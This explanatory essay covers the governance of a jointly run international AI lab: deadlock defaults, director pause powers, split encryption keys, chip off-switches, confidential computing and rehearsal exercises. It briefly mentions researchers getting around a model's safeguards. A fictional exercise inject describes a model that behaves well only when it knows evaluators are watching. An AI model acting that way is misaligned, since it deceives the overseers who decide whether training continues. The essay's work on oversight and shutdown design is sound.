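Forethought's nine founders might disagree about an ambiguous warning from a model in training. The council needs the votes of the US and at least five other founders to act. If each founder is equally likely to favour continuing or stopping, independently of the others, the chance of reaching that threshold is 18%, or 93 of the 512 possible combinations of votes.

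| Result of a deadlock | What the council must approve | Chance that training continues | Who can prevent the council from acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training continues | Stopping | 82% | The US, or any four others |
| Training stops | Continuing | 18% | The US, or any four others |

Both rows have the same countries, opinions and voting threshold, yet the chance that training continues is more than four times as high in one as in the other. Negotiators who spend months on vote shares and leave out the default may therefore be neglecting the more important clause.

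Under Forethought's draft, the US could continue a training run even if all eight allies voted to stop it. Stopping a run is not on the draft's list of major decisions, so it would need only a simple majority, which the US could form alone. But the draft also requires a supermajority to agree on a scaling policy, the rules for making models larger and more capable. Members could use that policy to list test results that would automatically pause training, and to require a major decision to resume it. They would have to agree on the policy before the first large run, because otherwise the US could start the run without it.

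A pause costs money even when the warning turns out to be false. If the $20.6 billion cluster that Abecassis and colleagues project for 2028 lasts four years, each idle week wastes about $100 million of its value, not counting salaries. A lab with close competitors also loses time. These losses are small compared with a catastrophe but large enough for members to resist pausing over every odd result.

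If deadlock stops the training run, any coalition large enough to block a decision can also demand concessions in return for its votes. Four allies could refuse to let training resume until their companies received more contracts. A charter could limit this by letting members block only over listed safety concerns, which an independent panel would review. It could also lower the voting threshold for resuming once a fixed time has passed, as Intelsat's interim agreement did for some deadlocked decisions. Lowering the threshold is risky if the danger is real, because a country that wants to continue can wait until it needs fewer votes.

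If a vote deadlocks, the lab should default to the option it can most easily reverse, since stopping is not always the cautious choice.

| Matter in dispute | Sensible result of a deadlock | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Starting a larger training run | The lab does not start | It can still start later |
| A run that fails an agreed safety test | The lab pauses and keeps a secure copy | It can resume from the same point |
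| Publishing model weights | The weights stay private | Nobody can recall published weights |
| Deleting model weights | The weights stay locked | Nobody can restore them if there is no copy |
| A model that hospitals already use | The existing version stays available unless it fails a safety test | A sudden shutdown could hurt patients |
| The annual budget | Last year's budget continues | One member could otherwise close the lab |

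These defaults would slow the lab down most when it wanted to do something new and powerful. Supporters of a lab that must stay ahead of its competitors may find this unacceptable. They would do better to argue for a lower threshold to start a run than for a rule that lets a run continue without a decision, because that would at least make someone responsible.

### Letting a director act first

Even a good default doesn't help if it applies only after someone calls a meeting. CERN's council normally gets 21 days' notice of a session and 10 days' notice of an extraordinary one. Its president can waive the 10-day period when a matter is extremely urgent and can hold the meeting remotely.

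Other rules could still delay a decision. Members must receive documents for an urgent decision at least seven days before the session, and must have a written proposal for any matter of substance. The council can waive either rule only if no member objects. On a strict reading, one country could therefore delay a decision by a week even after the president had declared an emergency. A physics laboratory can tolerate this because its director can normally switch off a faulty machine. The delay would be a serious flaw in an AI lab that needed its council's permission to stop a model from attacking other computers.

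The usual solution is to let a director act immediately for a limited time. CERN's council needs 17 of 25 votes to delegate extra authority to its director-general. Its Finance Committee also has an accelerated written procedure for urgent contracts, so even a cautious organisation can act quickly on tasks it has narrowly defined in advance.

The draft superintelligence agreement goes further. If waiting would create a security risk, the director-general can immediately change the limits on training, the size of computer clusters that must be monitored, or the boundaries of forbidden research. The change lasts 30 days. To last longer, it needs approval from the Executive Council, where either country can block it.

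Suppose a new training method makes small models unexpectedly dangerous, and the director-general lowers the limit from 10^24 operations to 10^23. If China wants to keep the new limit and the US doesn't, the old limit returns on day 31, although the danger hasn't changed. The time limit protects both countries from an overbearing official, but it also lets a country that prefers the old limit restore it by refusing to negotiate.

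The general veto might also allow either country to cancel the change before the 30 days are over. The text doesn't specify whether the director-general could issue the same change again on day 31. If so, the change could last indefinitely without approval. Lawyers for each side would probably discover these readings during the first emergency, when the two countries would find it hardest to agree on what the clause means.

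A shared lab could avoid some of these problems by letting its director pause training, disconnect a model or restrict access to its weights, but requiring the council's approval to enlarge a training run or release a model. All members would receive the evidence for a pause within hours, and the council would meet within three days. The pause would continue until enough members voted to lift it. The director would have considerable power under this rule, but mainly to delay the lab's work.

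The review should still be strict. Independent experts could report within a month on whether the evidence justified the pause, and the council could require new evidence before the director imposed another pause for the same reason. A live trial should test whether three days is enough for delegates to understand the evidence and reach their ministers.

The director also needs protection from the country whose project they have just stopped. If a simple majority could dismiss the director, the US could use its votes in Forethought's lab to install someone more willing to continue. Forethought's list of major decisions doesn't include appointing or dismissing the head of the organisation. CERN requires 17 of 25 votes for either, and the superintelligence agreement appears to require both the US and China to agree before recalling the director-general. A lab could also prohibit dismissing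 a director for ordering a pause until the independent review is complete. It would also need a deputy with the same powers, because the director might be asleep or on a plane when a dangerous model needs to be stopped.

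## Can members stop the host country from taking over the lab?

The host country can ignore a council's votes. If the members of Forethought's proposed lab voted to lock away a new model and the US government disagreed, American police could enter the data centre and American courts could give orders to the staff, while the other members could only protest. Forethought hopes to prevent such a takeover with data centres in several countries, shut-off switches for every founder and an encryption key that no country holds alone.

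A host country could seize the model or cut off the other members' access to it. No government is known to have seized a frontier model, but in June 2026 the US showed that it could cut off everyone else's access within hours.

### The export-control order of June 2026

Anthropic released two versions of a new model, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June. Three days later, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals, including its foreign employees, from using them. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order gave no specific details of the security concern behind it. The company had no reliable way to tell which users were foreign, so it switched off both models for everyone.

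Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the government was reacting to a report in which Amazon researchers got around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied that weaker models could do the same things, but it also trained a new filter to block the technique. On 26 June, the government let some American organisations regain access to Mythos, before any foreign ones. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

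Allies got no special treatment. The EU had negotiated for weeks to get an offer of access to Mythos, then lost it days later, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026) reported that Britain asked for an exemption and the US refused. Britain belongs to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance and would be a founder of Forethought's lab.

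An official assurance had not helped either. According to the Center for American Progress, an executive order of 2 June had disclaimed any mandatory licensing of AI models. But *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the system that emerged "de facto" licensing. In October the government had still not published its framework, so it was unclear whether companies could share models with foreign governments.

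This is better evidence about exclusion than about seizure, because the US never took the weights. The US also had a safety reason, though Anthropic thought it was weak, and members of a shared lab would want someone to be able to stop a dangerous model quickly. Partners have more reason to worry about the way the US acted, because it acted alone, gave few reasons and readmitted its own organisations first.

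### Data centres in several countries

Forethought proposes putting half the lab's computers outside the US. That alone would not have helped in June, because the order applied to an American company and covered foreigners anywhere in the world. If the lab hired the same company to run a data centre in the Netherlands, the company would still have to obey US orders. The lab would need to run its foreign sites itself or hire local operators.

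Foreign sites also do little to prevent a seizure. If the US obtained the weights, it could run the model on other American machines. But the remaining members could use the foreign sites to carry on without the US if they had a recent copy of the weights.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that an allied project could run its trained model in several member countries, or send the weights securely to licensed companies or agencies in each. But every extra copy gives thieves another target. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) favours keeping weights at a few sites and warns that protecting the weights from the most capable states could take many years. Two sites outside the main host country might be a reasonable compromise, since the members could lose one and still have a copy.

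A host planning a takeover would probably first stop sending copies abroad. The charter should therefore treat a missed copy as a warning and require the lab to pause until it explains the failure.

### Shut-off switches

Forethought's proposal doesn't specify whether one founder's leader could use the switches alone. If so, and each of the nine leaders had a 2% chance of doing so wrongly in a given year, the chance of at least one needless shutdown that year would be 17%. If three of the eight members other than the host had to agree to a shutdown, the chance would be below 0.1%, assuming they acted independently.

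If the US could turn off the foreign data centres, it could do so during a takeover and keep its own half running. Each site's switches should therefore belong to members other than its host.

A host could defeat an ordinary remote off switch by unplugging the network cable. Engineers can avoid this with a dead man's switch, which stops the machine unless it keeps receiving permission to run. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a version in which a digital licence lets a chip perform a fixed amount of computation. Once the chip has used up that amount, it shuts down or slows until it gets another licence.

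If the members issued licences for one day's work at a time, a host that seized the chips could use them at full speed for a day at most. But a fault in the licensing system would also stop the lab, which would cost about $14 million a day for a leading cluster in 2028.

The host's engineers could next try to alter the chips. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes building thousands of small security blocks into each chip, each controlling a simple but essential function such as addition. To bypass these controls, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits they control.

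Members can't yet rely on controls built into the lab's chips to stop a takeover. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes this kind of enforcement as largely theoretical, and finds no detailed design for letting several countries share the power to disable chips. The controls would also have to be part of the chip from the start, so the lab couldn't add them to machines it already owned.

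The host may also create its own kill switch. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) describes a July 2026 US House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, that would let the Department of Homeland Security order developers to slow or shut down frontier models after catastrophic incidents. A second switch makes it easier to stop a dangerous model, but it also gives the host another way to cut off its partners.

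### Splitting a key among nine governments

A computer encrypts a file of model weights by scrambling it with a key, which is a very large number. Each founder can then store a full copy of the scrambled file, so the founders only have to divide up the key. Threshold secret sharing, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, lets any large enough group recover the key and gives a smaller group no information about it. If the founders instead cut the key into nine pieces, losing one piece would lock everyone out.

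Suppose the key is 7, and any two of three countries should be able to recover it.

1. A computer picks a random number, say 4, and forms the line y = 7 + 4x. At x = 0, the line's height is the key.
2. It gives each country one point on the line. Country A gets a height of 11 at x = 1, B gets 15 at x = 2, and C gets 19 at x = 3. It then erases the key and the line.
3. If A and C later combine their points, they see that the line rises by 8 over two steps, or 4 per step. Going back one step from A's point gives 11 − 4 = 7.

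A can't find the key alone because many lines pass through its point. With ordinary arithmetic, A might still rule out some keys, for instance if it knew the line sloped upwards. Real systems prevent this by using only the remainders after division by a large prime number, so every possible key remains equally likely.

For six of nine founders, the computer uses a curve with five random numbers instead of a line with one:

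y = key + ax + bx² + cx³ + dx⁴ + ex⁵

Each founder gets one of nine points on a curve. Any six points determine the curve and therefore the key, but five are consistent with every possible key.

It takes six of the nine founders to unlock the model with the split key, and 28 of the 84 possible groups of six leave out the US. If the US took over the lab, six allies could still unlock their stored copies and run the model on their own machines.

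American negotiators might object that their allies could also unlock the model when there had been no takeover. The lab could instead split the key into two parts, give one to the US, and divide the other among the eight allies so that any five could recover it. This would match Forethought's voting rule more closely, but the US could then lock everyone else out by withholding its part.

Under the simpler scheme, any four founders can keep the model locked, and if four lose their shares, nobody can ever open the file. Spies might also steal one share this year and others later. The founders can counter this by regularly replacing their shares without changing the key. In the small example, adding 2x to the line changes the shares to 13, 19 and 25, but the key is still 7. A spy who combined A's old share of 11 with B's new share of 19 would get the wrong key, 3.

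### Protecting a model while it runs

The split key protects only stored copies of the weights. A computer must decrypt the weights before it can train or run the model, and training changes them continually for weeks or months. A host that can read the machines' memory while the weights are decrypted doesn't need anyone's share of the key. Computing on encrypted data is possible, but it is enormously slower.

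Confidential computing is the most practical partial remedy. The processor runs the model in a protected area that the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read, and encrypts data traveling between chips. It can also produce an attestation, which is a signed record of the software it has loaded. The founders could have their system release the key only to a machine whose attestation showed that it was running a program they had approved.

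The slowdown is now modest. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compared the same work with protection on and off, on one machine with eight Nvidia B200 chips. Well-configured systems lost about 1–3% of their speed when answering users, although badly configured ones lost 30–40%. Training slowed by 10–13%, almost entirely because the chips had to encrypt the data they sent one another.

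At that rate, protection would add at least $660 million to a $6.6 billion training run, the projected price of the leading run in 2028. The cost could be higher, because a frontier run links thousands of chips in many machines and Asad and Grunseid measured only one machine. They also assumed the protection was secure and did not test it.

The security is much less certain, especially against a host with physical access. Sources disagree even on whether Nvidia's newer chips encrypt the weights in their own memory. Asad and Grunseid describe the weights as encrypted there. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the H100 lacked this protection and the newer B100 added it. But *CloakLM* (2026) describes the weights as plain text on both generations, with access rules limiting which programs can read them. A lab's members would need to test the actual chips to settle this.

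Processors have a similar weakness. Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University placed a device on the connection between Intel processors and their memory, and used patterns in the encrypted data to work out some of the contents. Intel (2025) replied that its protection was never meant to cover such physical attacks. This gap may be acceptable for a bank renting computers from a cloud company, since an attacker would have to break into the building, but a host government could send its engineers in.

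The members would also have to trust Intel and Nvidia, because attestation ultimately depends on the manufacturers' own keys. Both companies are American, so an ally might fear that the US government could order them to approve a false record. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) suggests that two blocs that distrust each other could each build their own security processor. All data would pass through both processors, and the machine would lock if their outputs differed. The members would still need a tamper-proof case that both blocs trusted, perhaps with one bloc's case inside the other's.

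Aarne and Petrie think the duplication might raise the overhead from, say, 5% to 10%, which a rich lab could afford. Time is a bigger obstacle, because they expect existing commercial designs to be inadequate and physical defences to need a new joint effort. Until those defences exist, the founders of a US-based lab should assume that a determined American government could copy a running model.

### What legal immunity could add

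Countries that host international organisations normally give them some legal protection. The United Nations' 1946 convention on privileges and immunities bars governments from searching or confiscating UN property. It also exempts articles for the UN's official use from import and export restrictions. An AI lab would need a similar clause that expressly covered model weights and remote access to models.

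The clause would have to protect researchers' access to the model as well as the files themselves. US law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers model weights the clearest target for such controls. An order covering only the weights could therefore bar a lab's Japanese and British researchers from using their own model while their American colleagues kept working.

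It is less clear that the government may stop foreigners from merely using a model over the internet. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that users may not have received an export, because they never receive the weights or code. It also notes that Commerce cited a rule about military intelligence in certain countries, yet restricted foreigners from every country. These arguments might help Anthropic's customers in court, but they would do little for a lab whose foreign staff handle the weights.

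An exemption would also have to cover the lab's contractors. Under Forethought's plan, the lab would hire a company such as Anthropic, and an American company wouldn't be immune just because the lab was. The US has granted partial exemptions before. Since 2024, it has allowed much of its defence trade with Britain and Australia without individual licences.

Existing American law would be a weak basis for the lab's immunity. Under the International Organizations Immunities Act of 1945, the president can withdraw an organisation's privileges by executive order. The Supreme Court ruled in *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2019) that the act gives organisations only as much immunity as foreign governments have, which usually doesn't cover commercial activity. If the lab sold access to its models, that would probably count as commercial activity. Congress could give the lab stronger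 protection in a separate statute, but a later Congress could repeal it.

American courts sometimes hold the government to its agreements as a host. In 1987 Congress passed a law to close the Palestine Liberation Organization's observer mission to the UN in New York. A federal judge ruled in 1988 that the law didn't apply to the mission, because Congress had not clearly shown that it meant to override the UN headquarters agreement. The ruling came three months after the law took effect, which is long enough for a host to copy an AI model and build on it.

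Complete immunity for the lab would be a mistake, because a host needs to be able to stop a model that is attacking its power grid. The charter could let the host order a three-day pause if it shared its evidence with all members, after which the council would decide. The pause should also apply to the host's own agencies, so that the host couldn't deny others a model it was still using. If the host broke these rules, the other members could stop supplying its chip industry, a penalty that wouldn't depend on American courts.

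### Urenco, a jointly controlled nuclear company

Three governments have jointly controlled a dangerous technology for more than fifty years without any of them taking it over. Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany signed the Treaty of Almelo in March 1970 to develop gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium for power stations and can also enrich it for bombs. The British and Dutch governments each own a third of the joint company, Urenco, and two German energy companies own the other third. A committee of the three governments supervises matters such as exports, secrecy and safeguards against military use. Each government has one vote, and decisions must be unanimous.

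Urenco has plants in Britain, Germany and the Netherlands, so each country could have seized one. But none had much reason to. Britain already had nuclear weapons, and Germany and the Netherlands were NATO members that had promised not to build them. All three also had access to the same technology, so seizing a plant would have gained them little. The US would be much more tempted to seize the lab if it hosted the only AGI in the world.

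The worst breach at Urenco came through a contractor. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer, worked in the early 1970s for a Dutch company that did research for Urenco's Dutch partner. He got access to secret German designs when he was asked to help translate them. He returned to Pakistan in 1975 with centrifuge designs and knowledge of the suppliers, which helped the country build nuclear weapons. His network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

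Because the partners shared technology, a German secret reached a Dutch subcontractor, where Khan, a citizen of a fourth country, could copy it. An AI lab that concentrated on restraining its host could miss a thief like him. The theft would also harm the lab sooner, because Pakistan needed years to build working plants from the designs, while a thief could use stolen model weights at once.

Urenco's later agreements may be more useful to an AI lab. The US and France both host enrichment plants that use its centrifuges on a "black box" basis, which means they get the enriched uranium but not the secret centrifuge technology. The US has accepted sensitive foreign technology on its soil that it may not freely inspect. With confidential computing, it would have to accept something similar for AI, though with far more at stake.

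### Which safeguards members can test now

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) recommends that governments fund pilots of such hardware, starting with voluntary use and public audits. Members could also test most of the other safeguards on a small cluster, using a model that anyone can download.

| Safeguard | Possible test before a lab exists | What would remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Split key | Nine governments lock the model, then try to open it with three shares missing | Whether a government would give up its share under pressure |
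| Expiring licences | Three capitals issue daily licences, and the host cuts the connection | Whether switches built into future chips would resist tampering |
| Confidential computing | Expert attackers get the machines for a month and try to copy the weights | Whether a state has better methods that it keeps secret |
| Copies abroad | The main site goes offline, and another restarts the model from its latest copy | Whether a host would secretly damage the copies first |
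| Legal immunity | Each government's lawyers write an opinion on an order like the one in June 2026 | Whether a future government would follow the advice |

The attack on running machines should be tested first, because the other physical safeguards can't keep a model from a host that can copy it from memory. If the attackers succeeded, the founders would know to put the main site in a country less able to exploit a copy, or to give every founder a working copy. EFAI would be a sensible place for the trial, because it plans to publish its research anyway.

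## How a lab's decision procedures can be rehearsed

Members can test a split key or an off switch on a small cluster. It is harder to find out how nine governments would use a clause about pausing a training run, because that depends on which officials respond, how they interpret the clause and what they want. Chatham House recommends "off-the-shelf" treaty frameworks for use in a crisis, and wants AI safety institutes to have formal crisis mandates in advance. If nobody rehearses these texts, officials will use them for the first time in an emergency. In a rehearsal, they can make their first mistakes and lose only a few days' work.

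### Reading, talking and bargaining

The easiest test is to read the charter against a set of scenarios and ask, for each clause, who may act, how soon and with whose agreement. The choice of scenarios can bias the result. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) point out that an American list of emergency capabilities was skewed because 12 of the 15 scenarios behind it were about terrorism. They suggest choosing three yes-or-no questions and writing a scenario for each of the eight combinations of answers.

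Three yes-or-no questions could define the scenarios for testing a lab's charter, such as whether the danger is real, whether the host wants to stop, and whether every member is reachable. Their answers combine into eight scenarios. A drafter who imagined only reckless hosts might write a charter that handles false alarms badly. If the charter has 11 matters to settle and a lawyer spends half an hour on each in every scenario, the test takes 44 hours.

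Reading a draft is a good way to find what is missing from it. Forethought's draft, for example, has no quorum (the number of members who must attend for a vote to count), no procedure for emergency meetings and no clause on a director's powers. But you can't tell from reading a clause what a government will do with it when that government badly wants something.

Software can test some of a charter's rules before anyone adopts them. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), AI agents sharing a simulated resource write their proposed laws as short programs. The system tries each law on a copy of the simulation and reports the result before the agents vote. Lawyers could do the same with a charter's rules on votes, quorums and money, although no program can settle what counts as a "serious safety concern". Writing the programs would also be useful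 because the lawyers would first have to decide exactly what each rule means.

In a tabletop exercise, officials talk through a crisis as a facilitator reveals it. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played Cabinet members whose government had backed an AI model that criminals were now using for cyberattacks. In the second turn, a competitor released an equally capable model that anyone could download, so the players lost the leverage they'd had over the first developer. A tabletop for a shared lab could similarly let members solve the first problem with the host's help, then have the host refuse to help with the next.

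Tabletop exercises are good at exposing disagreements about who is in charge. They reveal little about how quickly the lab would reach a decision, because everyone the players need is already in the room.

A negotiation simulation with real diplomats adds private instructions and lets the players trade concessions. It can show which safeguards a delegation would give up first. If the host's team can always win the votes it needs by offering a few contracts, a supermajority rule is weaker than it looks. The diplomats can then swap countries and play again, which may change their minds about a veto they had just defended. But diplomats have good reason to hide their governments' real limits from one another, and no government risks losing an election over the result.

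A drill tests a single task over the real communication channels. The lab might send a coded message to all nine capitals at 3 a.m. on a public holiday and record when someone with authority to vote replies from each. This would uncover wrong phone numbers, expired security clearances and ministers without deputies. It would not show whether the people who reply would decide well. The first drill is expensive because nine governments must install and staff secure lines. Later drills cost very little, so the lab could hold them every month.

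### A shadow council

A shadow council meets regularly and decides real cases but has no power. Britain has one for interest rates. According to the Institute of Economic Affairs' *Shadow Monetary Policy Committee*, independent economists have met at this London think tank every quarter since July 1997 to recommend what the Bank of England should do. They vote by email in the months between meetings and publish their minutes.

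A shadow council for an AI lab could consist of nine former officials, each following the known policy of one country. In June 2026, they might have considered whether a shared lab should cut off foreign users of a model like Fable 5, and for how long. They would have to vote within the charter's deadlines, before anyone knew how the real case would end. After two years of monthly meetings, they would have 24 decisions and a written record of how they interpreted each clause. A single exercise can't provide that, and the record would help whoever drafts the real charter.

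A shadow council for a lab should leave an absent member's seat empty, because absences are one of the things it needs to test. Britain's Shadow Monetary Policy Committee (SMPC) instead keeps a pool of spare members so that it can always cast nine votes. According to the Institute of Economic Affairs' *SMPC Committee votes seven to two cut Bank rate*, the vote tally can depend on who takes part.

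The main weakness is that the votes have no effect. Econlib's *Heterodox views on monetary policy* quotes the Financial Times, which mocked the economists for gathering to "cosplay as their favourite Bank of England rate-setters". Members who face no consequences may be bolder than a government would be, or more consistent. They also see only public evidence. This matters less for interest rates than for AI safety, because most economic data are public, while the results of a worrying test may stay inside the company for months.

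### AI agents as players

AI agents can play all nine members hundreds of times overnight, for much less than one meeting of diplomats costs. Each agent gets a role, private goals, the charter and the same news. The organisers then change one clause of the charter, keep everything else the same and compare the results.

*Artificial Institutions* (Chupilkin, 2026) used this method on a small market. Four AI buyers and four AI sellers kept the same values, costs and basic instructions while the trading rules changed. The agents achieved 88.6% of the possible gains from trade when a central system matched sealed bids, but 56.4% when they bargained in random pairs. A lab could screen many versions of a quorum or voting clause this way, then test with human players only the few that produced very different results.

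The choice of model also affects the results. Gemini 2.5 Flash achieved all the gains with sealed bids but only 35% in a market where agents acted one after another. Claude Sonnet 4.5 achieved 64% with sealed bids and 81% in the sequential market. A clause might therefore look good only because it suits the model used in the rehearsal. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), a simulated dispute over Greenland, adds that giving every role to one model builds in a single geopolitical outlook. It recommends having people play the same game for comparison.

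In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) had six models replay four crisis simulations that groups of students had already played, with the same briefings and options. In the first round, the models chose the same action as the students 25–54% of the time. In the second round, which only three of the simulations had, agreement fell to 16–33%. The models mostly justified their choices in terms of stability and cooperation and rarely reasoned like adversaries. Because the human players were students rather than ministers, a model that chose differently was not necessarily wrong. But the fall in agreement is a reason for caution about how AI players behave late in a crisis.

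AI negotiators may also give in too easily. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026) reviews earlier studies which found that people could exploit them by being persistent, and that they conceded trades when a person would have held out. Drafters should therefore worry if AI members deadlock over a clause, but take little reassurance if the members agree.

Better instructions might make an AI player more realistic and its choices easier to explain. In *Playing the Adversary*, Wolfe (2026) had ChatGPT play Russia against fifteen NATO military representatives over five turns. The prompt gave weights to Russian institutions, penalised escalation and required one national decision each turn. The AI created dilemmas that split the allies, but experts found it more rational than the real Kremlin and couldn't tell why it chose some of its actions. Wolfe recommends giving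 the AI a clear objective and a profile of the country's leader, and making it record which alternatives it rejected and why. For an agent playing a lab's host country, the profile should probably describe a minister who hates to back down in public.

These experiments used models that their developers have since replaced. Newer ones may be better players, but organisers would need to compare them with people again to find out.

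### How to design an exercise

The US Federal Emergency Management Agency publishes a standard method for planning and evaluating exercises, the *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP)* (2020). It covers everything from seminars to full-scale exercises in which crews and equipment actually move.

Planners start with a few specific, measurable objectives, each with a deadline. In the manual's example, a city's staff must send out a public alert within 15 minutes of learning about a chemical spill. The planners then write a scenario to test these objectives and a timed list of injects, which are pieces of new information that force players to act. Each inject has a recipient and an expected response. Planners also keep extra injects in reserve in case the players don't do what the test requires.

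Evaluators record what happens, using a guide written for that exercise. The players discuss it as soon as play ends, while they still remember it. The evaluators then compare what happened with what the rules required and look for the underlying cause of each difference. Discussion alone doesn't improve the charter, so their after-action report lists the repairs, and each repair needs a deadline and someone responsible for it. The Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP) also requires follow-up until the work is finished.

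### A 72-hour exercise

The following exercise is an illustration. Nobody has run it, and the results are fictional.

Nine founding members share a lab. The host has 52 of their 67 votes, as in Forethought's draft, and can decide ordinary matters alone. The other eight members, A to H, have about two votes each. The charter also has four clauses for emergencies.

| Clause | Text under test |
|---|---|
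| Pause | The director may pause training over a serious safety concern and must promptly send all members the evidence |
| Meeting | The council meets within 72 hours; seven founding members form a quorum |
| Lifting | The pause lasts until the council lifts it, with the agreement of the host and two-thirds of the founding members |
| Secrecy | The council may exclude a member that reveals confidential information |

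Each member has two players, a delegate on the council and a minister whom the delegate can reach only by phone. Four more players act as the lab's director, its deputy, its head of testing and a manager from the company that trains the model, which makes 22 players in all. Controllers deliver the injects and play everyone else, including journalists.

The players' private instructions create the conflict. The host wants to continue training. A, B, C and G will support it in return for contracts. D, E and F want to keep the pause, and D will leak the evidence if it thinks the host is about to win.

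| Hour | Inject | Clauses under test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Tests suggest that the model behaves well only when it knows its evaluators are watching | Pause |
| 4 | A second team gets similar results but suspects a fault in the test | Pause |
| 8 | The host's minister demands that training continue because a competitor is two months behind | Pause, lifting |
| 14 | H's government resigns, and its delegate stops answering | Meeting |
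| 20 | A newspaper publishes the test results, and investigators trace the leak to D | Secrecy |
| 48 | Idle computers have now cost the members about $28 million | Lifting |
| 60 | H's new delegate joins but has no instructions | Lifting |
| 72 | The director asks the council for written orders | All |

If the director hasn't paused training by hour 2, the head of testing threatens to resign. If D hasn't leaked by hour 20, a controller sends out the newspaper story anyway.

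The exercise runs for three days in real time, and the delegates stay in their own capitals. Under HSEEP, it would count as a functional exercise, because people use the real procedures under realistic pressure but nobody works with a real model. A tabletop version could take an afternoon, but it couldn't measure how long members need to reach their ministers.

The evaluators use four main measures:

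- **Time to quorum** runs from the director's order until seven members are connected and have the evidence.
- **Time to decision** ends when the director has an instruction that every member accepts as valid, even if some dislike it.
- **Number of readings** requires a short interruption. Each delegation writes down what a disputed clause means without consulting the others, and the evaluators count the different answers.
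- **People never consulted** requires a list, made beforehand, of everyone who knows something important to the decision. The evaluators then check it against the call records.

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) suggests other measures for AI incidents, such as the time taken to judge how serious an incident is and the quality of what organisations disclose. Measuring disclosure quality would be useful here, because a director could meet the deadline by sending a summary that leaves out the second team's doubts.

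### From a finding to a new clause

In the fictional first run, the council reaches a quorum after 31 hours. At hour 44 the host asks to lift the pause, and A, B, C and G agree. Counting the host, five of the nine founders are in favor, which is too few for the motion to pass.

The host then proposes excluding D for the leak. This is an ordinary matter, so the host's 52 votes are enough. At hour 52 the host asks for another vote on the pause. Nobody has changed their mind, but only seven founders now vote, and five of them want to end the pause. The host announces that the pause is over because 71% of the voting members support ending it. E and F reply that this is 56% of the founding members, so the pause continues. The director has two opposite instructions and no rule for choosing between them.

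The evaluators stop play and ask how many founders must agree. They get three answers: two-thirds of all nine, two-thirds of those not excluded, and two-thirds of those voting.

A short program could have found part of this problem. If the host votes to lift the pause and there is a quorum, the other eight members can vote yes, vote no or stay away in 3,072 different combinations. In 420 of them, the result depends on whether all founders are counted or only those voting. In each of these, two members are absent and the other six split four to two. Drafters could easily overlook such an unusual case, but it took a player who wanted to win to see that a leak could cause it.

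The immediate cause is an ambiguous fraction. The underlying cause is that the drafters assumed everyone would attend, so they should check every other fraction in the charter too. Their new version of the lifting clause is longer:

> The council may lift a pause only if the host and at least five of the other eight founding members vote to do so. Absent and excluded members still count among the eight. During a pause, the council may withhold documents from a member but may not suspend its vote.

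Someone has to be responsible for fixing the procedure by a set date, so the lab's legal office has 30 days to get comments from all nine governments, and the members agree to hold a second rehearsal within 90 days.

That run should test the new clause under different conditions, with a warning that turns out to be a false alarm. Two members are missing again, four of the others want to resume training, and two refuse to agree unless their companies get more work.

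| Measure | Target | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to quorum | 24 hours | 31 hours | 22 hours |
| Time to a decision all members accept as valid | 72 hours | Not reached | 57 hours |
| Readings of the lifting clause | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| People never consulted | None | Head of testing; staff at the foreign data centre | Staff at the foreign data centre |

Everyone now agrees on what the clause means, but following it is expensive. Four allies are ready to resume at hour 40, but the pause lasts until hour 57, when a missing member returns and casts the fifth vote. At $14 million a day, those 17 hours cost about $10 million. The members might accept this expense as protection against a reckless host. Otherwise, the next revision to the rules could require every government to appoint a deputy who can vote when its delegate is missing. The staff at the foreign data centre also need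 to be on the director's call list, since nobody has spoken to them in either run.

### Who should play, and what should stay secret

The best players are the people who would make the real decisions, or their immediate deputies. Few ministers will spend three days on an exercise, but most could take two phone calls, which may be all they would do in a real crisis. The lab should also include its technical staff, because their presence is needed to test whether the council would think to ask them.

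The charter's drafters should watch the exercise but not play in it. They know what they meant, and if they explain a clause to the players, nobody will learn whether the text works without their help. Under the US Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP), planners and players are also normally separate, and the guidance for planners who must also play is not to give away sensitive details.

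A wider group can usefully review the text before officials rehearse the procedures. Facebook did this in 2019 with the draft charter for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions about posts. *Global Feedback and Input on the Facebook Oversight Board for Content Decisions* (Harris, 2019) reports that more than 650 people from 88 countries attended six workshops and 22 roundtables. Facebook (2019) then published their comments beside the relevant articles of the final charter. Some people thought 40 members was too few, others thought it was too many, and some suggested 41 to avoid ties. A shared lab could publish its findings in the same way, so outsiders could see which problems the drafters had fixed and which they had ignored.

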